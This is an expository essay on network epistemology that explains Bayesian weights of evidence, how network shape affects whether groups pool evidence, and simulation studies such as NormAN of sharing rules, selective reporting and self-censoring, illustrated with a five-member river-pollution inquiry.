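# Whether groups that share evidence through a network reach the truth, and how the shape of the network matters

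## The question, the measures of success and the networks

Network epistemology studies how the links between people affect what they come to believe. In one of its basic problems, each member of a group holds part of the evidence on a question of fact and can talk only to some of the others. The problem is whether the group will reach the belief that its combined evidence would support, and how far that depends on who can talk to whom. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have worked on it with theorems, computer simulations and laboratory experiments. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a survey of the field, Zollman concludes that the shape of a network has no simple relationship to the beliefs that form in it. Even whether more connections help or hurt depends on the case.

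Suppose a town appoints five people, A to E, to find out whether a factory has polluted the local river. A has a laboratory report showing that the water contains a solvent used by the factory and few other sites. B has gone through the factory's maintenance records and found no sign of a leak. C has talked to anglers downstream, who noticed nothing odd. D has tested mud from just below the factory's outflow pipe and found it clean. E has learned that dead fish also turned up upstream of the factory. If each person knew only their own evidence, A would be nearly sure that the factory polluted the river, while the other four would each lean mildly the other way. The conclusion they should reach together depends on how strong each piece of evidence is.

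### Weights of evidence

Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change a belief, is simplest when written in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 2/3 makes odds of 2. The likelihood ratio of an item of evidence is the probability of finding that item if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the hypothesis is false. The rule then reads:

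final odds = initial odds × likelihood ratio

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The weight of evidence of an item is the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, and so:

final log-odds = initial log-odds + weight of evidence

A positive weight favours the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. An item that is equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false has zero weight. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explanation of the theorem, recommends this form mainly because it gives a better grasp of how strong a piece of evidence is.

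The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the phrase "weight of evidence" in 1878, but the working method comes from wartime codebreaking. *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, by Turing's statistical assistant Good (1979), recounts that Alan Turing arrived at the same quantity on his own in 1940 or 1941. Turing also named its units. The unit on the natural-logarithm scale is the "natural ban", and the smaller deciban is about 0.23 of a natural ban. Good thought a deciban, or perhaps half of one, was about the smallest change in evidence that people can detect by intuition.

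Good's *Weight of Evidence* compares a fair die with a loaded one that shows a six a third of the time. A six is twice as likely from the loaded die, so each six has a weight of ln 2, or +0.69, in favour of loading. Any other face is four-fifths as likely from the loaded die and has a weight of −0.22. To judge the die, one adds up the weights of all the throws.

Good also gives a reason for using this scale and no other. The strength of an item of evidence should depend only on how probable the item is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. The final probability should depend only on that strength and the initial probability. These two requirements imply that strength must rise with the likelihood ratio. If strengths should also add, the only possible scale is the logarithm of that ratio, apart from the choice of unit.

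Simple addition works only if the items of evidence are independent of one another, both given that the hypothesis is true and given that it is false. If a manager's assurance that there was no leak were based only on B's maintenance records, it would add next to nothing to those records. Giving the assurance its full weight would count the same evidence twice.

The *full-evidence belief* of a group is the degree of belief that a Bayesian reasoner would have after seeing all the evidence held by anyone in the group. If the items are independent, we can compute it by adding each item's weight once, in any order, to the initial log-odds and converting the result to a probability. This assumes that everyone interprets a given item in the same way. Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) make that assumption explicit in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*, which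 introduced the NormAN simulation model. Any two of their simulated people who have the same evidence have the same belief, so every disagreement comes from a difference in what they have heard. Where people differ about what an item means, a group may have no single full-evidence belief.

### Three measures of success

Studies of group belief score success in different ways, and much confusion comes from treating the scores as one.

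- **Agreement with the full evidence** is how close the members' final beliefs come to the full-evidence belief. It grades the exchange of information, and a group does well on it when every item has reached everyone and nobody has counted an item twice.
- **Truth-tracking** is how reliably a final belief or verdict matches the fact. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) sets out what this presupposes: a true answer that does not depend on anyone's judgement, as with the weight of an ox that a crowd tries to guess.
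- **Majority competence** is the probability that a majority vote of the group is correct.

A group can weigh all its evidence correctly and still be wrong. Suppose a group has five independent items of evidence, each of which points to the right answer 80% of the time. The items are equally strong (each has a weight of 1.39 in either direction), so a group that pools them perfectly sides with the answer that more items support. It errs when three or more items mislead. Exactly three mislead in 5.12% of cases, four in 0.64% and all five in 0.03%, which makes 5.8% in total. A member who has only one item and talks to nobody errs 20% of the time. Pooling therefore removes most of the error, but further discussion cannot remove the rest. When exactly three items mislead, the full-evidence belief gives the truth a probability of only 0.2, so a group that reasons correctly from all five items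 will arrive at 0.2.

*Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2024) proves that the available evidence limits how often a majority vote can be right. In the model, one of two options is correct, and each source of evidence yields a noisy number that tends to favour the correct one. With five sources and a fairly high level of noise, someone who had all five would be right 86.8% of the time, and someone who had only one would be right 69% of the time. No majority vote based on these five sources can be right more than 86.8% of the time, however many people vote and however long they talk beforehand.

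Dietrich and Spiekermann also distinguish two meanings of "all the evidence". The "efficient" opinion rests on every source that somebody in the group has, so it is the verdict that corresponds to the full-evidence belief. The "ideal" opinion rests on every source there is, including those that nobody in the group has found. Discussion can at best bring a group to the efficient opinion. To get closer to the ideal one, the group needs more evidence, for instance from new members.

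A group should aim at the full evidence, even though it can mislead, because it misleads less often than any part of it would. Turing noticed that the expected weight of evidence in favour of a true hypothesis is never negative, so on average new evidence moves a Bayesian reasoner toward the truth or not at all. If Good's die is fair, about one throw in six still moves the reasoner 0.69 in the wrong direction, while each of the others moves the reasoner 0.22 in the right direction. The average movement toward the right answer is only 0.07 per throw, so a short run of throws can easily go the wrong way.

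Some studies measure success as though the full evidence always pointed to the truth. In *You All Need to Hear This* (2026), a model of deliberating jurors, the better-supported alternative counts as the true one by definition, so anyone who has all the evidence is right. *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (Stein, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation in which the truth is separate from the evidence and the evidence can mislead. But it scores each simulated person by how far their belief moves toward certainty in the truth, as though the full evidence always justified certainty. This does little harm there because the simulation has 100 people with one item of evidence each, and the items are right 59% of the time on average. A rough calculation suggests that the pooled evidence would point the wrong way in only one or two runs out of a hundred. Scoring a committee of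 five this way would be a serious mistake, because their pooled evidence would be wrong much more often.

The majority's accuracy can also change while the accuracy of the individual members stays the same. In the example with five equal items, if each member holds one item and votes on it, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. This is as good as perfect pooling, because the vote counts the items. If A instead speaks first and the other four adopt A's opinion, each member is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is also right only 80% of the time, because all five are wrong whenever A is.

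Hahn, von Sydow and Merdes (2018), in *How Communication Can Make Voters Choose Less Well*, found a milder version of this in simulated electorates of 4 to 100 voters. They gave every voter a "shadow" who received the same information from the outside world but never talked to anyone. When that information was right 55% of the time, talking made individual voters more accurate but left their majority vote almost 20 percentage points less accurate than the shadows' majority vote, even in the largest group. The voters told each other only whether they thought a claim was true or false, without passing on their evidence, so the result doesn't count against sharing evidence. It does show that discussion can make a group's members more accurate while making their vote less accurate. Voting also discards information, because it gives every voter the same weight however strong their evidence is.

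### The networks

A network here is a list of the pairs of people who can talk to each other. Two linked people are neighbours, and links work in both directions unless stated otherwise. Five shapes come up often in the literature.

In a *complete network*, everyone is linked to everyone else, as in a committee around one table. In a *ring*, also called a cycle or a circle, each member is linked only to the two people beside them. In a *star*, one central member is linked to each of the others, who have no other links, roughly as in an office where staff report only to the manager. A *wheel* is a ring plus one central member linked to everyone in it.

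Older psychology papers use "wheel" to mean the star, which has a hub and spokes but no rim, so an old experiment on "wheels" and a recent simulation of "wheels" may use different networks. If the central member of a star drops out or keeps quiet, nothing can pass between the others, but in a wheel the rim still connects them in a ring. With five people, the wheel has twice as many links as the star.

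A *small-world network* is sparse, but has many triangles and a few long links that keep paths short. A standard way to build one is to arrange people in a circle, link each person to the two nearest people on each side, and then redirect some of the links to people chosen at random. Assaad and colleagues redirect each link with a probability of 0.2. Modellers like this structure because many social and biological networks have it. The concept has little meaning for a group as small as five.

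Three quantities describe how these shapes differ. *Density* is the share of possible links that exist. *Clustering* is how often two neighbours of the same person are neighbours of each other, averaged over all members, with members who have a single neighbour counted as zero. *Path length* is the fewest links a message can cross to get from one person to another. The first four columns of figures below are for five people, and the last is for a hundred.

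| Network | Links | Density | Clustering | Average path length | Average path length, 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wheel | 8 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 1.2 | 1.96 |
| Ring | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 25.3 |
| Star | 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.98 |

In a group of five, the ring and the star look much alike. In a group of a hundred, a message never has to cross more than two links in the star but may have to cross fifty in the ring. Both networks then have a density of about 2%, so density alone is a poor guide to how fast evidence can travel. Density is also hard to compare across groups of different sizes. Someone with four neighbours is linked to everybody else in a group of five, but to only 4% of the others in a group of a hundred. Some studies therefore report the average number of neighbours, or average degree, instead. Hahn, Hansen and Olsson (2020), in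 *Truth tracking performance of social networks*, report average degree and clustering when they ask which networks bring undecided people to a true opinion.

### The five-member example

In the river inquiry, the hypothesis is that the factory polluted the river. All five members start undecided, giving the hypothesis a probability of 0.5, or log-odds of zero. Their items of evidence are independent.

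| Member | Evidence | Weight | Likelihood ratio | Belief on this item alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Solvent in the water | +3.0 | 20.1 | 0.95 |
| B | Maintenance records | −0.9 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| C | Anglers' accounts | −0.8 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| D | Clean mud at the outflow | −1.1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| E | Dead fish upstream | −0.7 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The four negative weights add up to −3.5 and A's weight is +3.0, so the sum is −0.5 and the full-evidence belief is 0.38. Everything the five know between them makes the factory somewhat more likely to be innocent than guilty, even though the strongest single item, by a wide margin, is evidence of guilt.

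The total of −0.5, about two decibans, only slightly favours innocence, and each of the four negative items is needed to keep it below zero. Someone who had heard everything except E's report about the fish would have a total of +0.2 and give the factory's guilt a probability of 0.55. Without D's mud samples, the probability would be 0.65. Even with all the evidence, a probability of 0.38 means that, if the weights are right, the factory is guilty in 38 out of 100 cases like this. A group that pools everything correctly and clears the factory will be wrong in those 38 cases.

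## When every piece of evidence is passed on

The five people in the river inquiry arrive at the full-evidence belief of 0.38 only if all five items reach all of them. This can happen on any *connected* network, meaning one in which a chain of links joins every member to every other. Four conditions together guarantee it:

- Each item has a label, such as "A's laboratory report", by which people recognise it when they hear it again.
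- People repeat items without changing them.
- Nobody forgets an item.
- Everyone eventually passes on every item they hold to all their neighbours.

E's report about the dead fish, for example, eventually reaches every member because a chain of links leads from E to each of them. E eventually gives the report to the first person on the chain, who remembers it and eventually gives it to the second, and so on. The same is true of every other item, and there are only finitely many items and members, so at some point everyone has all the evidence. If the members started from the same odds and agree on the weight of each item, they all add up the same five numbers and get −0.5.

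The argument holds only if the network is connected, but the network can otherwise have any shape. A group connected in a ring therefore reaches the same belief as a group in a complete network. The shape affects only how long this takes and how many links the group has to maintain.

### Speed and cost

Suppose a group has 50 members with one item of evidence each, and in every round each member passes on everything they know to all their neighbours. An item then crosses one link per round, so for everyone to receive all the evidence, the group needs as many rounds as there are links between the two members who are furthest apart.

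In a complete network of 50 members, every item of evidence reaches everyone in one round, but the group has to maintain 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 links. The wheel has 98 links, 49 around the rim and 49 spokes, and needs two rounds because any item can go to the centre and out again. The ring has only 50 links, but an item needs 25 rounds to reach the opposite side.

Small-world networks come in between. Modellers usually build them from a circle in which each person is linked to the nearest two people on each side. With 50 people, this circle has 100 links and needs 13 rounds to get all the evidence to everyone. Redirecting a fifth of the links at random typically cuts this to between five and seven rounds. The wheel is faster and has two fewer links, but it depends heavily on the person at its centre.

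Each person has to take in as much evidence in a sparse network as in a dense one. Each member lacks 49 items at the start, so the group needs at least 2,450 successful deliveries on any network. In the complete network, each person receives all 49 items at once, whereas in the ring nobody hears more than two new items in a round.

People rarely tell each other everything they know at once. Stein and colleagues, for instance, cap the number of items that two people can exchange at a meeting. The table below compares unlimited forwarding with a rule that lets each member announce one item per round to all their neighbours, assuming that members announce items in the best possible order. For the wheel and the small-world network, the last column gives a lower limit, found by counting how many new deliveries a single round can produce.

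| Network of 50 | Links | Rounds, everything forwarded | Rounds, one item each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1,225 | 1 | 1 |
| Small-world | 100 | about 5–7 | at least 16 |
| Wheel | 98 | 2 | at least 25 |
| Ring | 50 | 25 | 48 |
| Star | 49 | 2 | 50 |

The complete network is no slower under this rule, because everyone can announce their own item to everyone else in the first round. The star goes from two rounds to 50 and becomes slower than the ring, because its outer members can hear each other's evidence only from the central person, who has 50 items to announce one at a time. In the wheel, people on the rim can pass on about half of the items while the central person announces the rest.

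These figures also assume that nobody wastes an announcement. If the person at the center of the star picks an item at random each time, they will often repeat themselves and will need about 225 rounds on average to announce all 50.

### Stopping early

If talk stops before every item has arrived, the shape of the network affects what people believe as well as how fast they get there. Suppose the river inquiry uses a ring, in the order A, B, C, D, E and back to A, and that everyone forwards everything they have. After one round, each member knows three items:

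| Member | Items known | Total weight | Belief that the factory is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | E, A, B | +1.4 | 0.80 |
| B | A, B, C | +1.3 | 0.79 |
| C | B, C, D | −2.8 | 0.06 |
| D | C, D, E | −2.6 | 0.07 |
| E | D, E, A | +1.2 | 0.77 |

Before anyone spoke, four of the five leaned toward innocence. After one round, a vote would find the factory guilty by three to two. A second round would bring all five to 0.38. If they had all talked around one table, they would have reached 0.38 after the first round.

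### The NormAN model

NormAN (Normative Argument Exchange across Networks), a simulation model by Assaad and colleagues, lets researchers study this kind of exchange using evidence that depends realistically on the facts.

A simulation begins with a world, represented by a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with tables that give the probability of each variable's values given the variables that point to it. It is separate from the social network. The modeller picks one variable as the hypothesis and others as possible evidence. In a well-known medical example, the hypothesis is that a patient has lung cancer, and the evidence includes smoking, bronchitis, shortness of breath and an X-ray. The program first sets whether the patient has cancer, then draws each item of evidence at random according to its probability given that fact. If 20% of people with lung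 cancer have bronchitis, a simulated patient with cancer has a 20% chance of having it. The evidence therefore tends to point to the truth but can mislead.

The simulated people all know the diagram and its tables, which they use to work out how probable the hypothesis is given the items on their own list. With an empty list, they believe the hypothesis to the degree that matches its base rate. Each step of the simulation then has two parts:

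1. **Inquiry.** With a set probability, a person discovers one item at random that they did not know, up to a maximum number of discoveries.
2. **Communication.** With another set probability, a person sends one item from their list to all their neighbours. Neighbours who lack the item add it to their own lists and recalculate their beliefs. The others ignore it.

Three rules determine which item a person sends:

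- Under the *random* rule, they pick any item they know.
- Under the *recency* rule, they send the item they heard last with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise another one at random. Hearing an old item again makes it the latest.
- Under the *strongest-item* rule, they send the item that best supports their current view. The program measures this by how far each item on its own would move a person from the base rate.

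Assaad and colleagues compared the rules in a complete network of 50 people who each had one item of evidence and could not discover more. Under the random rule, everyone came to the same belief because everyone eventually sends every item. The recency rule also brought everyone to the same belief, but more slowly, and the popularity of items rose and fell in waves. The strongest-item rule breaks the fourth condition, since people hold back their weaker evidence, and it can leave a group permanently divided. Under the first two rules, agreement took longer in a small-world network.

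In *Opinion Averaging versus Argument Exchange*, Hahn, Assaad and Burton (2024) used the random rule on small-world networks. In a sample run, all the evidence together justified a belief of 0.965. After ten steps, the beliefs of people who exchanged evidence were clustered around that figure, while copies of them who averaged their opinions with their neighbours' had a mean belief of only 0.64.

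A group that pools its evidence often ends up more confident than its members were at the start. If two people each have an independent item of weight +1, each believes the hypothesis to degree 0.73, and after they share these items both believe it to degree 0.88. Psychologists have long observed that discussion tends to push groups further in the direction they already lean, and have offered social explanations such as the wish to fit in. Assaad and colleagues reproduced the shift in most of their runs with only Bayesian reasoning and honest exchange, so a group that becomes more extreme may be reasoning well.

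Two details of NormAN affect how its results compare with the argument for connected networks. First, its benchmark, the "optimal posterior", uses all the evidence in the simulated world, including items nobody has found. It corresponds to Dietrich and Spiekermann's "ideal" opinion and can differ from the group's full-evidence belief. If a world has nine items and each of ten people starts with one at random, on average about three items are held by nobody. With 50 people the problem nearly disappears. Second, people in NormAN share nothing while their belief equals the base rate, and modellers can require a larger gap between the two before people share. Someone whose pieces of evidence cancel out may therefore fail to pass them on.

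### Why labels prevent double counting

In a ring of five, each item can reach the same person from both sides. If B hears about the solvent from A and later from C, B might add the weight of +3.0 twice. With everything else counted correctly, B's total would then be +2.5 instead of −0.5, and B would be 92% sure that the factory is guilty. Labels prevent this error because B can check whether "A's laboratory report" is already on the list and add it only if it isn't. B's belief depends only on which items are on the list, so it doesn't matter how many routes an item arrives by.

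Labels solve only the problem of repetition. Two different items can still overlap in what they show, as when a manager's assurance rests on the maintenance records. NormAN's simulated people handle this correctly because their shared diagram records how the items depend on each other. One of the worlds supplied with the model reconstructs the case of Sally Clark, who was wrongly convicted of murder after two infants in her family died. The prosecution relied on the tiny probability of two such deaths from natural causes. It overlooked that the children, being related, might have shared an underlying condition, and that murdering two children is also extremely rare. Labels distinguishing the two deaths would not have shown how one death affected the probability of the other.

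### When people read the evidence differently

Real discussions are partly about what the evidence means. *Capturing Argument in Agent-Based Models* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the reasons people offer, the links between premises and conclusions, and the use of arguments in debate. In basic NormAN, people exchange only reasons, because everyone already agrees on what follows from them.

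Suppose instead that C knows of another plant that uses the same solvent, and so gives A's report a weight of only +1.5. Once everyone has all five items, C's total is −2.0 and its belief is 0.12, while the others are at 0.38. Forwarding the same items again won't reduce this difference, but it would help if C told the others about the second plant, which is itself evidence.

Differences of this kind can make sharing harmful. *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (Assaad, 2025) simulates ten people who each run one test per round for 100 rounds. Each test points to the truth with the same probability, which Assaad varied from 0.51 to 0.9. When everyone read the tests correctly, sharing results made people more accurate than the other methods Assaad tried, including not talking at all. Assaad then gave each person a private bias, which amounts to adding a fixed number between −0.1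 and +0.1 to the weight of every piece of evidence. When people were biased and the evidence was weak (a probability of about 0.6 or less), sharing results made them less accurate than not talking.

If tests are right 55% of the time, each has a weight of 0.2 in one direction or the other, and the average movement toward the truth is only 0.02 per test. Two people in five have a bias below −0.02, which outweighs that movement, so they drift away from the truth. They drift further the more results they see, and someone with eight neighbours sees 900 results instead of 100. Once tests are right more than about 61% of the time, the evidence outweighs even the largest bias. Bias is therefore most dangerous where evidence is plentiful but each item is weak, and small biases are less of a risk for a committee with five substantial items.

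*Contagious Misinterpretations* (2026) models people who share both their beliefs and their readings of the evidence, possibly through two different networks. Their readings converge on a geometric average that gives influential people more weight. If people who read the evidence correctly dominate the exchange of readings, they can correct a group whose beliefs would otherwise follow those who misread it. But a group that was doing well can be misled if people who misread the evidence dominate, even though all the data are sound. The shape of the network now affects the final belief itself, because it determines whose readings count most.

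### Selective and false reports

NormAN's simulated people never invent evidence. In *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning*, Schöppl (2025) kept this restriction but made a quarter of a group of 30 serve an industry's interests. In one version, these members knew from the start which pieces of evidence happened to be misleading, and shared only those. The rest used the random rule on a small-world network.

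Without industry influence, the group's average error started at about a third and mostly disappeared after 60 to 70 steps. The industry's members, who shared evidence selectively, roughly doubled the error between steps 10 and 50, although they never lied and about a fifth of the runs contained no misleading evidence for them to share. In the long run the others would still find and circulate everything, and the industry's members even helped by bringing true items to light. An outsider who asked the group's opinion at step 30 would get a much worse answer than one who waited.

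In a second version, the industry's members chose to investigate uninformative questions and filled the discussion with the results. This did less damage, but some of the error remained after 100 steps.

The waiting helps only if evidence can get around the people who hold it back. An item known to one honest member will reach the others if the honest members remain connected without the selective ones. A selective member at the centre, like one who keeps quiet, can stop evidence from spreading in a star but only slow it down in a wheel. In a ring, two selective members who are not neighbours split the honest ones into two groups.

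A lie is harder to deal with, because full forwarding carries an invented item to everyone as reliably as a genuine one, and the item's label makes it look like independent evidence. If someone in the river inquiry made up a witness statement of weight +2.0, all five members would put the probability that the factory is guilty at 0.82.

### Loss and distortion

An item that fails to arrive does little harm if people keep repeating it, and the same is true of an item that somebody forgets. Distortion is more serious. Suppose an item says yes or no, and each retelling reverses it with a probability of 5%. After *d* retellings, the probability that the report still matches the original is:

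(1 + 0.9^*d*) / 2

The chance that a report still matches the original is 95% after one retelling and 90.5% after two, but only 53.6% after 25. Even if the original settled the question completely, a report of it has a weight of at most 2.9 after one retelling, 2.3 after two and 0.14 after 25. A ring of 50 people would work perfectly if messages were passed on accurately, but with these errors each person gets almost no evidence from the far side.

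A Bayesian who knows how often messages change as they are passed on can discount each report by the right amount, and many independent reports can make up for the weakness of each. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026) examines what happens when people are unsure of this rate. Its simulated people are Bayesians who start with the same beliefs, and their network can have so many links that everyone would learn the truth almost for certain if they knew the rate. Even in such a network, uncertainty about the rate leaves people close to the original sources with different beliefs from people further away, however many original sources there are.

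## When people pass on only their strongest evidence

People in a discussion tend to make their best point and rarely list everything they know. The strongest-item rule is a simple model of this habit. In the river inquiry, members who lean toward guilt send their item with the largest positive weight, and those who lean toward innocence send the one with the largest negative weight. Members hold back their weaker evidence, but they don't lie, forget or count an item twice.

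### The river inquiry, round by round

Suppose that in each round, each of the five members sends one item to all their neighbours at the same time. In a complete network, the inquiry succeeds after one round. Everyone starts with a single item, which is therefore their strongest, so each member sends it and all five then have all the evidence, which totals −0.5.

When the members form a ring in the order A, B, C, D, E, each has three items after the first round. In the second round, B and E now lean toward guilt and pass on A's solvent report, which is new to C and D. C still leans toward innocence and passes on D's mud samples, which are new to B. All the other messages repeat what their recipients already know.

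| Member | Before talking | After round 1 | After round 2 and finally | Final belief in guilt | Evidence never heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3.0 | +1.4 | +1.4 | 0.80 | C's and D's |
| B | −0.9 | +1.3 | +0.2 | 0.55 | E's |
| C | −0.8 | −2.8 | +0.2 | 0.55 | E's |
| D | −1.1 | −2.6 | +0.4 | 0.60 | B's |
| E | −0.7 | +1.2 | +1.2 | 0.77 | B's and C's |

Before the discussion, the group would have voted four to one to clear the factory, which is the verdict the full evidence supports. After the discussion, all five would find it guilty.

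The order of people around the ring makes little difference. Five people can form a ring in 12 ways, and in every one a majority ends up leaning toward guilt. In the six rings where A and D are not neighbours, everyone does.

A wheel does slightly better. With A at the centre and B, C, D and E in order around the rim, A has all five items after the first round, and each person on the rim lacks only the opposite person's item. A now leans toward innocence and sends D's mud samples, the strongest item on that side. B lacked only this item, so B joins A at −0.5. C, D and E each lack a weaker item that nobody sends, and they end at +0.2, +0.4 and +0.3. The group finds the factory guilty by three votes to two.

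With B, C or E at the centre instead, only two members end up leaning toward guilt. Whatever the central person knows at the start reaches everyone in the first round. The solvent report and the mud samples are the strongest items on their sides and will spread anyway, so putting A or D at the centre wastes the position. It is better used for someone whose evidence would otherwise reach only their neighbours.

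In a star with A at the centre, four of the five people end up leaning toward guilt. With anyone else at the centre, four lean toward innocence, as the full evidence supports, but three of them are far too sure. They put the probability of guilt between 0.06 and 0.14, when given the full evidence it is 0.38. These three never hear the solvent report, because the central person hears it, still leans toward innocence on the other four items, and doesn't pass it on.

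### Why the talk stops

Under this rule, people send something new only if they hear a stronger item for their side or change sides. After the second round in the ring, all five people lean toward guilt and have the solvent report, so they send it to each other in every later round. At least three people still have each of the four items of evidence for innocence, but nobody shares them because everyone leans toward guilt.

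The complete network succeeded only because everyone spoke at once. Suppose instead that the five sit around one table and speak in turn, starting with A. The other four hear about the solvent before they have said anything. All of them lean toward guilt, and from then on everyone repeats A's report. The final totals run from +1.9 to +3.0, so the group is unanimous and very confident.

Of the 120 possible speaking orders, 118 end with a majority for guilt. Only the order E, C, B, A, D brings everyone to −0.5. The order E, C, B, D, A also ends with a verdict of innocence, but the other four members reach it without seeing all the evidence. A speaks last, leans toward innocence after hearing the other four items, and so keeps the solvent report back.

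These results depend on the strongest item pointing one way and the total pointing the other. If A's report had a weight of +4.0, the full evidence would total +0.5 and favour guilt. After the same conversation in the ring, all five members would then reach the correct verdict, but they would be overconfident, with totals of +1.2 or more.

### Fifty people and ten items

Assaad and Hahn (2024), in *Rational Polarization*, tested the rule systematically in the NormAN model. They arranged 50 simulated people in a circle and linked each to the same number of nearest people on either side, with no long-range links. They varied the number of neighbours per person from two, which makes a plain ring, to 48, which links each person to all but one of the others.

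Ten people chosen at random each received one item of evidence. The other 40 had no evidence and started with a belief of 0.5. Nobody could find more evidence, so the discussion could only spread what the ten already had.

The items differed in strength. In the most balanced set, five items favoured the hypothesis, five counted against it, and the two sides cancelled out exactly. The strongest item on each side had a weight of 2.2, enough by itself to move an undecided person to 0.9 or 0.1. Assaad and Hahn then raised all the likelihood ratios to produce five more sets, with full-evidence beliefs of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99. They ran every combination of network, evidence and sharing rule 100 times, each time until beliefs stopped changing.

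When people chose items at random or favoured recent ones, everyone reached the full-evidence belief in every run, however sparse the network. Under the strongest-item rule, beliefs stayed scattered. Assaad and Hahn measured this dispersion as the root mean square distance of people's beliefs from the group's average. It is zero if everyone agrees and 0.5 if half the group is certain the hypothesis is true and the other half is certain it is false.

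Dispersion was greatest, at 0.32, when people had two neighbours and the evidence was perfectly balanced. Beliefs in these groups lay at many points across a range of about 0.9, rather than in two camps. A group split evenly between beliefs of 0.18 and 0.82 would have the same dispersion. With 48 neighbours and the most conclusive evidence, dispersion was almost zero.

Both factors matter for the same reason the river inquiry stopped. Someone with two neighbours hears nothing new once both have sent their strongest item, while someone with 48 has many more chances to receive the missing evidence. When the evidence is balanced, there are strong items on both sides, so people who have heard different items can reach very different conclusions. If nearly all the evidence points one way, a missing item matters less.

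More links help, but they do not guarantee agreement. Two opposed groups formed in the complete network that Assaad and colleagues simulated, and each kept repeating its own strongest evidence.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Dispersion shows how far people are from each other, but not how far they are from the full-evidence belief. If we measure error as the root mean square distance from the full-evidence belief, the two quantities are related by:

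error² = dispersion² + (average belief − full-evidence belief)²

Error can therefore never be smaller than dispersion. Assaad and Hahn's dispersion figure of 0.32 means that the average error in those runs was at least 0.32. But low dispersion does not guarantee low error, because a group can agree on the wrong belief.

For example, during the discussion of the river inquiry in the ring, dispersion falls from 0.26 to 0.11, but error rises from 0.27 to 0.30. Someone who measured only dispersion would conclude that the discussion had succeeded.

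In *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement*, Stein, Romeijn and Mäs (2025) simulate groups whose members have conflicting interests. Members with limited information can reach a consensus even though full information would leave them in fundamental disagreement. In such groups, too, agreement is a poor sign that everyone has heard the relevant arguments.

### Avoiding disagreement

Schöppl and Hahn (2024), in *Exploring Effects of Self-Censoring through Agent-Based Simulation*, measured both dispersion and error in a simulation of people who select their evidence to keep the peace. These "agreeable" people remember which side each neighbour last argued for and reply with a true piece of evidence for that side.

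The simulations had 20 people in a small-world network, each starting with one of six items of evidence about a murder case based on Agatha Christie's *Witness for the Prosecution*. The hypothesis was always true. Everyone spoke at each of 25 steps. Schöppl and Hahn varied the share of agreeable people from zero to 100%, ten percentage points at a time, and the rest followed either the random rule or the strongest-item rule. In some runs people spoke to each neighbour separately, and in others they sent one message to all their neighbours.

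In separate conversations, agreeable people made random sharers both less accurate and more divided. An agreeable person with one neighbour who argues for guilt and another who argues for innocence tells each what they want to hear. Neither neighbour receives the evidence from that person that could change their mind, so a division that arose by chance at the start can last.

Groups that used the strongest-item rule began with much more error and dispersion than groups that shared at random, and agreeableness made both considerably worse. Without agreeableness, two neighbours on opposite sides at least send each other their strongest opposing evidence. Agreeable members don't, and if they have to share an item against their own view, they choose the weakest one they know.

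When people sent each message to all their neighbours at once, agreeable people matched the side that most of their neighbours had argued for. Among random sharers, error rose even higher than in separate conversations, while dispersion stayed much lower. An early majority for one side drew in more and more people, who spread all the evidence for that side and none for the other, so the group largely agreed on the wrong answer.

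Broadcasting did less harm among strongest-item sharers. Someone who disagreed with the majority would still hear evidence against their own view from agreeable neighbours, because those neighbours were matching the majority. Most people's first item also pointed the right way, so the majority was usually right. A group in which most members start with misleading items would not have this protection.

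### Selection on purpose

The members who served an industry in Schöppl's simulations instead chose their evidence to mislead. When they shared only misleading items, beliefs were more than twice as dispersed at the start as in a group without such members. In one run, all the evidence together justified a belief of about 0.89, but two of the nine items happened to point the other way. The industry's members sent those two repeatedly, and for a while the whole group held similar, wrong beliefs.

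True statements can mislead in subtler ways when pieces of evidence depend on each other. Suppose a patient has an abnormal X-ray, which suggests lung cancer. If the patient also has tuberculosis, someone who wants to hide the cancer can truthfully report the tuberculosis, which would also explain the X-ray. Schöppl notes that NormAN allows for this tactic.

Schöppl's groups largely recovered because most of their members shared at random. Nobody in the river inquiry wants to mislead, but the group never recovers because everyone passes on only their strongest evidence. The sharing rule that most members follow can affect the group's final belief more than the motives of a few.

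### What listeners make of silence

NormAN's simulated people draw no conclusions from what their neighbours leave out, though a more careful listener could. In *Learning from Shared News*, Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti (2022) model people who receive new evidence in every period and have some friends who pass on only evidence for one side. In their model, this selection does not systematically distort the beliefs of a listener who understands it, because the listener can treat a friend's silence as evidence.

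Suppose a friend receives a report about the factory in 80% of weeks, and each report is right 60% of the time. The friend passes on only reports of guilt. If the factory is guilty, the friend is silent in 52% of weeks, and if it is innocent, in 68%. Silence therefore has a weight of −0.27, while a report has a weight of +0.41. If the factory is in fact innocent, reports arrive in 32% of weeks, and the average movement per week is:

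0.32 × 0.41 − 0.68 × 0.27 = −0.05

The listener moves slowly toward the truth, even though every report received supports the opposite conclusion. A listener who ignores silence moves +0.13 per week in the wrong direction.

The listener also receives evidence directly, which can correct the mistake if it is accurate enough. Let *q* be the probability that a report is right and *L* the weight of one report. If the factory is innocent, the listener's own reports add an average of (1 − 2*q*)*L* to the case for guilt, and the friend's add (1 − *q*)*L* when the listener ignores silence. Both figures are multiplied by the probability of receiving a report, but this is the same for both people and doesn't change the sign of the sum. The sum is (2 − 3*q*)*L*, which is positive if *q* is below two-thirds. The listener therefore eventually becomes certain of the factory's guilt if reports are right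 60% of the time, but learns that it is innocent if they are right 80% of the time.

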